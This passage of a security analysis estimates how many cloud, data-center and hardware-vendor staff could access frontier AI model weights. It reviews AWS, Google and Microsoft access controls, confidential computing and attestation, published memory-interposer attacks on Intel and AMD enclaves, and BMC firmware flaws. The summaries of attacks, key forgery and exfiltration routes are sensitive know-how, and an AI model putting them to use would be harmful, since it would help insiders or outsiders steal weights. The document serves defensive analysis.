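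NCC Group's reviewers worked mainly from interviews with Nitro's engineers, including the lead engineer, and from documents they could read only on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. NCC Group wrote that it could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told it or confirm that the finished system matched the design.

The review is fairly good evidence that AWS set out to build a system its operators cannot see into, because experienced reviewers who question the lead engineer have a reasonable chance of noticing a contradiction. The review is much weaker evidence about what any particular server does.

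In conference slides, AWS (2026) said the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", which is too broad given what NCC Group left out. The same slides list a 2026 white paper on a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and refer to a "mathematical proof of correctness". A proof about the code that separates customers could cover part of what the review omitted, but it would not show that a given server is running that code.

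### Google's controls on its own engineers

Google tries to ensure that almost none of its engineers can get into production systems alone, though it does not claim that they have no way in. Most staff have no shell on production machines and work through "safe proxies", tools that carry out a fixed set of commands and require a colleague's approval for the risky ones. An engineer who needs more access can request temporary membership of a production role, which requires a business reason and a colleague's approval and typically lasts less than a day.

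A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell if another authorized person approves. Google makes one exception to this two-person rule, for when its staff might otherwise be locked out of their own systems. It keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

These rules vary in strictness. Google Cloud says that Borg itself has the highest level of protection, but that individual services may need more time to adopt the latest controls. In 2020 it also wrote that highly privileged employees "continue to pose a unique risk".

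The number of these engineers who count as having access to weights depends on the definition. A count of people who could get a usable copy by acting alone would exclude most of Google's reliability engineers but include anyone who can use the lockout keys. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, if extended to other companies' staff, would include every Google engineer who is eligible to join a relevant role, even those who have never asked to. Google's document does not state how many engineers are eligible, how many people can use the lockout keys, or how large the "few teams" are.

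### What Google lets the customer see and refuse

Google offers customers two further tools. Access Transparency gives customers a log of when Google's staff access their content, but it does not prevent that access. Access Approval requires staff to get the customer's permission first. According to Google Cloud, Access Transparency covers Compute Engine, Google's server rental service, and Cloud TPU, which rents out Google's own AI chips. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists the same two services for Access Approval.

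Both have exceptions. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases that produce no log entry, such as when the law forbids Google to tell the customer, or when the access comes from Google's standard automated systems. Google requires several people to review the code of those systems. The customer's log would not show a copying function hidden in a routine program, so that review is the main protection against an engineer who tries to hide one there.

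Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* lists the same exclusions for approvals and adds another. In a time-sensitive outage, the system may approve a request automatically, without waiting for the customer, and it records that it did so. Google turns off automatic approval for some products with stricter data controls, including one for customers who want their data handled under European rules.

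Access Approval may also be a poor fit for an AI company. Google Cloud warns that its uptime guarantees do not cover disruption made worse by the tool, and advises customers who need high availability and fast support not to use it. A developer that serves a model to millions of people needs both. It could require approval only for access to its stored checkpoints, but the servers that answer users also hold readable weights.

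### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* says that service teams have no standing administrator privileges or access to customer content. Engineers must request temporary access through Lockbox, an internal tool that limits access to what the task requires. To remain eligible, they must repeat their training every year and their screening every two years.

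With Customer Lockbox, the customer also has to approve an engineer's request, and Microsoft emails the customer's chosen approvers when one is waiting. A customer has to turn the feature on for its whole organization, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). It covers Azure virtual machines, storage and the service that offers OpenAI's models, among others. Microsoft rents out GPU servers as virtual machines, so the feature presumably covers those too, but it might not cover a cluster built specially for OpenAI.

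Microsoft's engineers can sometimes get access without sending the customer a request through Customer Lockbox, its approval system. This can happen in emergencies, and Microsoft gives major outages and security incidents as examples. Directions on Microsoft also lists outside legal demands and cases where an engineer sees some customer data by accident. Google can likewise bypass its own approval system in an emergency.

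| Control | Effect on the provider's engineers | Accelerator servers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro System (Amazon) | Prevents access, according to AWS | Covers Trainium, Inferentia and GPU servers | Unencrypted storage volumes |
| Access Transparency (Google) | Records access | Covers Cloud TPU and Compute Engine | Automated systems; legal bans on telling the customer |
| Access Approval (Google) | Requires the customer's approval | Covers Cloud TPU and Compute Engine | Same as above; automatic approval in urgent outages |
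| Customer Lockbox (Microsoft) | Requires the customer's approval | Covers Azure virtual machines, presumably including GPU servers | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands |

### When the provider runs the model

All four controls protect the provider's customer. A developer that rents servers and loads its own model onto them is the customer, and the weights are its content. When a cloud company runs the model as a managed service, the customer is usually a business that sends prompts to the model, and the weights belong to someone else.

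On Amazon Bedrock, the model runs on servers in the Bedrock service team's account. Nitro should keep the engineers who maintain EC2 out of those servers' memory. But the Bedrock team acts as EC2's customer, and a customer can normally log in to the servers it rents. Nitro alone would not stop the team from reading the weights, so any barrier would have to come from how Amazon built Bedrock.

AWS names several services that it designed with "zero operator access", including EC2 and its key management service. Bedrock is not among them, but AWS presents the list as examples, so this is only weak evidence that Bedrock lacks that design. For systems where staff may need to reach customer data, AWS describes controls more like Google's, with minimal, temporary permissions, approval by several people for sensitive operations, and monitoring. Even if these controls work well, some Amazon employees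 must be able to deploy and update the software that loads Claude's weights on Bedrock. They may do this entirely through automated tools and never see a weight file.

In April 2026, Google folded Vertex AI into a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Dooskin, 2026, *Securing the Agentic Era*). In its list of services covered by Access Transparency, Google warns that staff access to customers' data on this platform "isn't always logged". One gap it lists is that Google does not promise to log its own staff's access when a customer serves a model it trained itself and packages the serving software in its own container. An AI developer could therefore get a less complete log from Vertex AI than it would by renting servers from Compute Engine and doing more of the work itself.

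Microsoft runs Foundry, a platform for building with AI models. Its Customer Lockbox covers the OpenAI service, but it asks for approval for access from the business using the service, which has its own prompts and files to protect. Yet Microsoft has also held some of OpenAI's unreleased weights, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. For other developers' models, a listing in Foundry does not establish who handles the weights, because a platform can pass requests to machines that the developer runs.

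Google's and Microsoft's documents on these controls don't identify which employees load, update or repair a partner's model. They mostly cover who can read a customer's records, which is what a bank or hospital would want to know. Anthropic or OpenAI may have received much more detail in private.

| Arrangement | Who operates the service | Who can handle the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's software on rented servers | The developer, on the provider's machines | The developer's authorized staff, plus any provider staff with exceptional access |
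| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | The Bedrock service team controls the account; how many of its members could read the weights is not public |
| Google Vertex AI | Google | Not specified in Google's access documents |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Not specified in Microsoft's access documents; may differ by model |

A developer that wants a small, well-understood list of people who can access its weights therefore has a reason to rent servers rather than use a managed service. Renting adds some of the developer's own engineers to the list, since they now run the model, but the developer knows who they are.

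### People who could change the system

Staff at the provider write and install the software that controls access, so an engineer who cannot read any customer's memory today might be able to help build a hypervisor that copies it.

Both Amazon and Google try to stop any one employee from making unauthorized changes to their systems alone. NCC Group judged that AWS's development procedures would prevent even a Nitro developer from adding an unauthorized function to the system. Google requires a colleague to review code and settings before most programs run in production, although it exempts some early-stage work and experiments that involve no sensitive data.

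These rules offer much less protection if the company itself wants the change, as in the theft Habryka imagined. Such a theft would need many more participants than one by a lone engineer, so someone might refuse or report it, but Nitro would not make it technically impossible. NCC Group gave no assurance about later changes in policy, whether AWS chose them or was forced into them.

The providers could probably produce better numbers than anyone has published. AWS reports that it allows no shared accounts and can trace every operator action to a named person. Google audits each grant of temporary access to its most sensitive roles. Either company could tell a developer how many people had exceptional access last month to the systems running the developer's model, and how many were eligible to request it. Counting the people who could change the software would be harder, because the count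 depends on how many of them would have to cooperate.

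## What laboratory attacks show about physical access to servers

Nitro, Access Approval and Customer Lockbox limit what a cloud company's engineers can do remotely, but they do much less to stop a technician who opens the server. Since late 2024, academic researchers have repeatedly used cheap equipment and physical access to a server to break Intel's and AMD's protections for data in memory. The researchers controlled the machines they attacked, and such attacks would be harder for a technician in a guarded data center.

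### How much of a model one server holds

A technician can take only what is on the machine, but a single server can hold a full copy of a large model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 TB. A server with eight accelerators, each with 192 GB of memory, can hold 1.54 TB, which leaves about half a terabyte for answering users.

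A developer can also spread one copy of the model over 72 accelerators, so that each holds about 14 GB. If four of them share a circuit board, the board holds about 56 GB, less than 6% of the model. Nobody could run the model without the contents of the other 17 boards.

Spreading the model out protects it less than this arithmetic suggests, because a server's local drive or host memory may hold the whole model's weights.

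### Confidential computing, step by step

Accelerators can compute only with decrypted weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at the scale of frontier models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Confidential computing therefore decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a program or virtual machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on the server. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The hardware also disables debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside the TEE.

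A developer in another city cannot see whether a server really works this way. Attestation is meant to provide the evidence, and a developer can make the key to the weights depend on it:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The TEE creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public half of the pair. The signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
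3. The TEE sends the report to a key service, which holds the key to the encrypted weights.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer approved.
5. If both are right, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it over.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The provider can store the encrypted files and deliver them to the server without being able to read them. But anyone who can forge the hardware's signature can ask the key service for the key.

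### What Anthropic and Pattern Labs asked for

Habryka used *Confidential Inference Systems* as evidence that Anthropic's providers fell short. The paper, which Anthropic wrote with the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for running finished models. It assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host machine, the network and the storage. A cloud provider has that control, and so does anyone who has broken into the provider's systems.

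On that assumption, the weights must stay encrypted outside the TEE. The developer must be able to confirm which program decrypts them, and that program must use them only to run the model. If the provider builds the program alone, the developer cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore wanted each side to be able to read the source code and check that the finished program matches it, ideally by rebuilding the program and comparing the results.

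The protection must also extend to the accelerators. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE. Others have to rely on the processor's TEE, an approach the paper calls "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted between the two chips.

Where the key service runs strongly affects how many people count as having access to the weights. The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own service, but the provider then has both network and physical access to it and could use it to decrypt the weights. Anyone at the provider who can get around the service's rules may therefore have effective access to the weights without going near the server. AWS says its operators have no access to its key management service. A developer who doesn't want to depend on such a claim can run the service on its own machines or inside a TEE, though this takes some difficult engineering.

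A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists several threats that would remain even in a well-built system. An attacker might freeze memory chips (a threat RAND also mentions), tamper with the hardware before it reaches the data center, or steal the keys that sign attestations. The paper leaves out training, insecure backups and the links between accelerators, although a model spread over 72 accelerators depends on those links.

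According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's advice, a developer that aims for SL4 or SL5 needs trusted execution environments (TEEs) with protection against physical attacks.

### Four attacks with cheap hardware

Intel and AMD sell several confidential computing technologies. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt the server's main memory, which sits in modules that plug into the motherboard. The four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, which can observe or interfere with the traffic between them.

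Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built the interposer for Battering RAM in 2025. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team extended that attack to newer servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a September 2026 attack by a group that included researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich and Google. In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory.

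| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Hardware tested | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and a modified operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
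| DDRop | One brief visit, plus control of the hypervisor and startup firmware | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, the memory of another virtual machine and forged attestations |

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment against AMD's protections. Intel and AMD issued software fixes for BadRAM, but Battering RAM bypassed them. Battering RAM does not work on DDR5 memory, so it matters less for the newest servers.

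SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the WireTap researchers extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes. The key is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, but it may be worth as much, because an attacker who has it can sign a report for a TEE that does not exist.

TEE.fail did the same on a DDR5 machine that Intel's own checks showed as fully up to date. The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, on a type of server that has at least 16. This was enough to recover keys, but copying a large model this way would be very awkward. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

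DDRop is more worrying for theft of bulk data. The interposer makes the memory discard an update. The processor then reads the old data as current, because the encryption hides the data but does not show how recent it is. On TDX, the researchers used this to switch another virtual machine into debugging mode and copy its memory in readable form. They then restored the original settings, leaving the victim no sign of the theft. This worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional, stricter mode would block it but would not prevent forged attestations.

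According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack on DDR5 servers to interfere with memory traffic rather than only observe it. Its interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. The researchers published the design, so a thief would not have to design their own.

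### The manufacturers' response

Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues. After TEE.fail, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations. Intel indicated that it could not fix the encryption in current processors with an update. The DDRop researchers told both companies about their work before publishing it.

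*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM and TEE.fail share a weakness. The processor always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, which an observer can exploit. Fixing this requires new hardware. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have the weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect 1 TB, roughly the size of the model in the example.

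*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that the company that runs the hypervisor on a rented server usually also owns the building. AMD's design does not require the customer to trust that company's control of the software, but it does require the customer to trust the same company not to attack the running hardware. The customer therefore has to trust a technician who attaches a device to a working server, but not one who handles hardware that is switched off.

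The Intel and AMD systems in these experiments therefore do not provide the protection against physical attacks that RAND calls for at SL4. A developer that wants this protection has to get it from the building and the people who guard it.

The low prices matter less than they may seem to. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make access by a machine's operator economically or logically unviable. But even the roughly $170,000 that earlier research estimated for an interposer setup is very little next to the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Chuang and colleagues built one for under $1,000. Cheaper equipment mainly adds possible thieves who have no organization behind them, such as a technician with a grudge.

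Some attacks need no hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a flaw in AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. An engineer who controlled the hypervisor on a server with that flaw could do this without a technician's help.

### Which findings reach Nvidia's accelerators

None of the four interposer attacks read an accelerator's memory. The interposers fit under the memory modules that serve the main processor. Nvidia's data-center accelerators have their memory in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer.

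Nvidia's confidential mode also protects data in transit. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the link between processor and accelerator, and the links among accelerators in a larger system. The accelerator releases the keys for these links only after attestation succeeds. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential programs on many servers, notes that the accelerator needs a processor that has its own TEE and anchors the attestation.

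TEE.fail used that dependence to attack Nvidia's attestation. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then passed Nvidia's check while running programs, including the front end of a language model, without protection. They did not gain access to the accelerator's memory, but the check used to decide whether a machine should receive secrets approved one it should have rejected.

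For a developer, a forged report could be as bad as an open accelerator. If the developer's key service accepted the report, it would send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected server, and a thief who also had the encrypted files could read them. The thief might not need to enter the data center, because a key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor could also accept a report forged with an attestation key from a machine the thief bought.

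Developers can prevent this by accepting only listed processors in buildings they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checks on a machine's location. With a list, the thief has to attack a listed machine, so it matters again who has physical access to those machines.

DDRop suggests a second route. In one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the processor's TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so someone who could read that TEE's memory might capture the weights between those steps. In their other design, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, so the processor never has a readable copy. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not try to extract a large model by this route.

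All four attacks were on Intel or AMD processors, so they do not show whether a technician could read the memory of Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs. A server without confidential computing has no memory encryption to break, and an administrator may be able to read the weights directly, so it is no safer even though these attacks do not apply to it.

### What a guarded data center changes

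The researchers chose their server, knew what was running on it and could retry after a failure. They also controlled its software, which is probably the biggest difference from a technician's situation. TEE.fail needed a modified operating system, and DDRop needed control of the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine. At a large provider, a technician may have physical access to a server while a reliability engineer has the login. AWS says nobody can log in to its Nitro servers.

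A technician also has to find the right machine. A repair order can identify a server by its rack and fault without naming the customer, and in a hall with thousands of servers, the chance of opening one that holds a particular model may be small. The chance is higher at a site built for a single developer, such as Amazon's Indiana campus, because that developer uses most of the servers.

Keeping visits short would offer limited protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues can install their device in minutes and then carry out the attack entirely in software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives a time of three minutes for TEE.fail. Someone has to shut the server down to install the device, which leaves a record, but servers are often shut down for repairs.

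Large data centers typically have guards, badge readers, cameras and locked racks, and many require visitors to have an escort. These measures make it risky for an outsider to try to reach a server. *TEE Anchor* reasonably points out that machines in closely guarded places are harder to attack physically. But the guards are supposed to let technicians in, and De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who might use DDRop. A camera can show who opened a rack but not what is under a memory module. Having a second technician inspect every server after memory work would be a more direct safeguard.

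Amazon also runs clouds for secret US government work, so it presumably knows how to guard against its own staff. But it may not take the same precautions in its ordinary commercial data centers, where they would be expensive and slow down repairs.

An attacker still has to get the data out of the building. Sending one terabyte at a gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, long enough for a monitoring system to detect the transfer. A portable drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket and avoids the network. Searches at the exit might find the drive, but they would be unlikely to find a stolen key, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

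A key is useless without the encrypted files, and failed drives are one source of those files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep encrypted weights for years, hoping to get the key later. So it makes sense to destroy old drives on site even when everything on them is encrypted.

### A lone technician and a team

The obstacles get much smaller when people cooperate. The comparison below assumes a server with confidential computing.

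| Obstacle | Lone technician | Technician and engineer | Team with management's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a server that holds the weights | Hard, except at a site with one customer | The engineer may be able to look it up | Management can have one assigned |
| Controlling the server's software | Usually impossible | Possible, unless the provider's design prevents it | Possible, if enough staff cooperate to change the design |
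| Working unobserved | A few minutes, probably on camera | A few minutes at the rack, then remotely | As long as the team needs |
| Getting the data out | A pocket drive past the guards | A pocket drive or a monitored network | Little to stop it inside the building |

The experiments make it plausible that a technician and an engineer with enough skill could together obtain the weights from some of the Intel and AMD systems tested. They do not show that a technician could do so alone. Confidential computing on this hardware offers little assurance against a team backed by an executive, the kind Habryka had in mind, because its designers assumed that the owner of the building would not attack the machines.

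In the earlier example, five of the developer's employees could copy the weights, two of the provider's engineers could read the server's memory, and ten technicians could handle encrypted drives. If the developer turns on confidential computing and it works as designed, the two engineers lose that access, and the number of people who, acting alone, could take the weights falls from seven to five. But if any engineer and any technician could defeat the protection together, there are 20 such pairs, and each of the provider's 12 people belongs to at least one. A developer that reports five should also state its assumption that nobody at the provider cooperates.

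## What firmware research shows about chip and hardware vendors' staff

The attacks on server memory need someone beside the machine. An engineer at a company that makes chips, circuit boards or firmware could affect a machine from another country, because the machine runs the company's code. Researchers have found many serious flaws in this code, but nearly all of their evidence concerns outsiders who exploit mistakes rather than employees who abuse their position.

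### How a vendor's employee can affect a machine

The management controller, accelerators, network cards and drives in an AI server each run their own firmware. The vendor normally signs new firmware with a private key before releasing it, and the device checks the signature before installing the file. The signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but not that the code is harmless. An employee who can get malicious code signed can therefore run it on every device that installs the update.

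| Route | Sight of the weights | Control of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Controller firmware | Usually indirect, by taking over the server | Yes |
| Accelerator firmware | Possible, since accelerators hold decrypted weights | Of the accelerator |
| Network-card firmware | Possible, if weights cross the card unencrypted | Of the card, perhaps more |
| Drivers | Yes, in host memory | Yes |
| Remote diagnostics | Fragments, unless the engineer gets a login | Only with a login |
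| Field repair | As for a data-center technician | As for a data-center technician |
| Returned parts | Only from unencrypted drives, in most cases | No, but stored passwords may open other machines |

A driver is the program that lets the operating system use a device. On a bare-metal server, the developer chooses which driver version to install, which gives it more control over drivers than over most of the vendor's other code. Other vendor software can be just as powerful. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, describes a July 2025 flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which the major cloud providers use in managed AI services. A malicious program could use the flaw to break out of its container (an isolated package of software) and take full control of the host.

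Operators often send logs and crash reports to the vendor for remote diagnosis. A crash report might include a small piece of memory containing some weights or an encryption key, but not a terabyte model. A live support session is riskier if the vendor's engineer gets a login, because the engineer can then do whatever a cloud engineer could with the same login. Field engineers who repair servers on site have roughly the same opportunities as technicians, so a count that includes technicians should include them too.

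Returned circuit boards rarely contain weights but may contain passwords. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) examined controller firmware from 40 vendors and found that a common management protocol requires controllers to store passwords in recoverable form. On Supermicro's controllers, a single key in the public firmware unlocks the stored passwords for a whole product line. A repair worker could recover a password from a returned board, but it would be useful only if the operator had reused it and the worker could reach the management network.

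### The AMI flaw

AMI makes MegaRAC, a type of controller firmware. According to Eclypsium, several large server makers use it, including Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, which has the highest possible severity rating. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker could alter part of a web request so that the controller treated it as coming from its own server, which gave the attacker full administrative access without a password.

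On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used in practice. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for US federal agencies to deal with it. Eclypsium says this was the first management-controller flaw in the catalog. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or victims, and it does not establish that anyone has used the flaw against an AI company or to copy weights.

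The attackers needed only a network path to the controller, not help from anyone at AMI. A mistake by AMI's programmers may therefore have given strangers more power over some servers than most AMI employees had. The number of affected machines could be very large. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that Eclypsium warned in 2023 that two earlier AMI flaws could expose millions of devices.

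### From the controller to the weights

Someone who controls a server's management controller usually still has to take over the server itself to reach the weights. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows how they can do this. The company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI controller firmware and built nine working exploits. From the controller, the team changed the server's startup settings and opened a shell on the host without a host password.

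Secure Boot, which is meant to let only signed software start, was off during that test, but the team showed that they could turn it off through the controller. If the server later loaded a model, someone with this access could probably read the weights in ordinary memory.

Some controllers have more direct access to a server's data. Moore describes an older HPE controller that can read and write host memory through a 16 MB window without the operating system detecting it. A one-terabyte model is about 62,500 times the size of that window, but an encryption key fits easily. In 2019 researchers used such access to recover keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. A server's settings can block this access, and Moore found it harder to get on newer Supermicro servers.

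The evidence on accelerators is thinner. Nvidia's systems have a second management controller for the accelerator board. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes a flaw in eight-accelerator Hopper systems that could let an administrator of the server's main controller gain administrator access to the second one. GCVE (2025) records the same kind of flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Both entries list code execution and information disclosure as possible results, but that does not show that an attacker could read the accelerators' memory.

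Moore found that parts on a server's internal management bus, including network cards and power supplies, do not have to prove their identity. Some servers' main controllers also mishandle the replies these parts send. A network card with faulty or malicious firmware might therefore attack the main controller. If so, the people who can access model weights would include staff at companies that make even minor parts.

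An attacker also needs a way to get the weights out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, names management networks as one possible route. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) notes that these networks can connect thousands of servers in a GPU cluster and that companies often leave them outside their main security systems. A developer's limits on outgoing data may not cover a network that the provider runs for maintenance.

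Moore's survey suggests that effective access can change quickly. Attackers could easily exploit 8.3% of the 130,448 devices on companies' internal networks without credentials, using known methods. Moore's new findings raised that figure to 29.2%, although nobody had granted new permissions. These were ordinary corporate networks, and a large cloud provider may do much better.

With bare-metal rental, former customers are also possible attackers. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer could leave malicious firmware in a server's controller, where it would remain when the next customer rented the server. Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable a channel between the server and its controller that could otherwise allow such tampering.

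### When the signature check fails

A faulty signature check can let people install malicious firmware without a signing key. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia had found such a flaw in Supermicro's controllers and that Supermicro had disclosed it in January 2025. The controller used a list inside the uploaded file to determine which parts to check. An attacker could change the list so that the controller checked the genuine code but installed something else.

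*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's first fix. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes a second bypass and concludes that the third round of fixes, released in January 2026, worked. The repairs took more than a year. Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, and on one motherboard, someone with full control of the controller could still bypass the new checks because of where they run.

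Someone with administrator access to the controller had to install the malicious file, knowingly or not. The flaws were therefore most useful to people who already had that access, such as a cloud provider's engineers, and to outsiders who had gained it through another flaw or could trick an administrator. Anyone with temporary access could use the flaws to gain control that survived a restart, without help from Supermicro.

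Binarly gave Supermicro working malicious files as proof of the later flaws, so before customers had a fix, the employees who handled the reports presumably had files that would pass the check. There is no sign that anyone misused them.

None of these cases involved a vendor employee abusing signing authority. This is only weak evidence that such abuse has not happened, because an insider's malicious release would have a valid signature and come through the official channel. A researcher who later found the harmful code might also have trouble telling whether the flaw was deliberate or careless.

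The official list of signers may also be incomplete. Ivanov reported that one Supermicro motherboard accepted test keys for parts of its startup check. Supermicro replied that additional checks used its production keys. Companies often guard test keys less carefully than production keys, so if a device accepts test keys, more people than the vendor intended may be able to sign its startup code.

### Why a headcount fits vendors badly

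Suppose a firmware vendor has 3,000 employees. Four of them can each release an update alone, and 200,000 servers install its updates automatically. Counting all 3,000 would be absurd because most of them have no influence on any server. Counting only the four is more accurate, but it gives them the same weight as four data-center technicians, who might each handle a few dozen machines in a week, even though the vendor's four employees could affect all 200,000 servers.

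The number could also be higher than four. Perhaps 50 programmers write code for each release, and any of them might hide a flaw that the reviewers miss. None of them could release the code alone, but they might not need to if the signers routinely approve whatever passes the tests.

Every AI developer whose servers run the firmware would count the same four people. If three developers each reported four vendor employees, an outsider adding the figures would get 12, although there were only four people and a single point of failure. For this group, it would be more useful to report how many people at each vendor can release an update alone, and what share of the machines that hold weights would install it without further approval.

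Some chip vendors are also cloud providers, as Amazon is with its Trainium chips and Google with its TPUs. Their firmware engineers are both vendor staff and cloud staff, and a developer cannot assume that an independent company will check their work.

### Approval, split signing and public logs

Customer approval can take effective access away from the four signers in the example. If the customer examines every update before installing it, a malicious signer also needs someone on the customer's side to cooperate or miss the problem. But on a rented server, the vendor's customer is usually the cloud provider, so the AI developer might never see the update.

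Approving a firmware update adds little if the customer checks only its signature. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that an attacker could trick an administrator into installing a malicious file that passes this check. Customers may also struggle to examine an update properly within RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates. If they take longer, they may remain exposed to attackers already exploiting a flaw like AMI's.

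RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design, with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Vendors' staff would have far fewer chances to change a machine after installation. But these limits make the design unsuitable for most services, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Vendors can also split signing authority. If a release needs approval from any two of the four signers, nobody can issue one alone, although any of six pairs still could. This protects well against a single bribed employee or stolen key, but much less against a programmer who hides a flaw, unless at least one signer reads the code carefully.

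With a public log, the vendor publishes a fingerprint of every firmware release in a record that it cannot quietly alter, and devices reject any file that is not in the log. An insider could then no longer secretly send a special version to one AI developer's servers, because other customers and researchers would see that an extra release existed. Attestation could help a customer confirm that a machine was running a logged version. The log would not stop an insider from putting malicious code in an ordinary release, but it would preserve evidence for later investigators.

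### What the standards leave out

Existing security standards give developers limited help with this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. Many of the usual controls still apply, but the standards were not written with AI training in mind.

The think tank found that accelerators, network cards and switches all add firmware that an operator has to trust. Only a few vendors make this specialized equipment, so buyers have less power to demand better terms. If a vendor refuses to tell a provider who can sign an update, the provider may have no other supplier to turn to.

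The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because an attacker who takes over one part may be able to spread across a cluster. It recommends treating these systems as the most sensitive class of network, restricting access to controllers, vetting firmware suppliers and setting stricter update rules for more sensitive sites. Its analysis covers sites with one owner and one tenant. In a rented data center, the developer, provider and vendors must also agree on who does this work, and IAPS considers such divided responsibility one of the most urgent areas for improvement.

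*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ranks firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers. It discusses supply-chain and insider threats briefly but leaves the security of suppliers and personnel to a separate project, so it does not specify which vendor employees an operator should vet. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does call for screening outside developers and listing their names.

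## Recorded cases of outside staff and privileged engineers misusing access

Laboratory attacks and firmware flaws indicate what cloud or hardware companies' staff might be able to do, but not whether they abuse their access. Two Google engineers abused theirs, one in 2010 or shortly before and the other in 2022 and 2023. In 2025, reporters revealed that Microsoft had let engineers in China direct work on US military systems, though nobody has shown that any of them stole anything. In 2026, contractors at Anthropic's suppliers used models without permission.

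### The reliability engineer who read users' accounts

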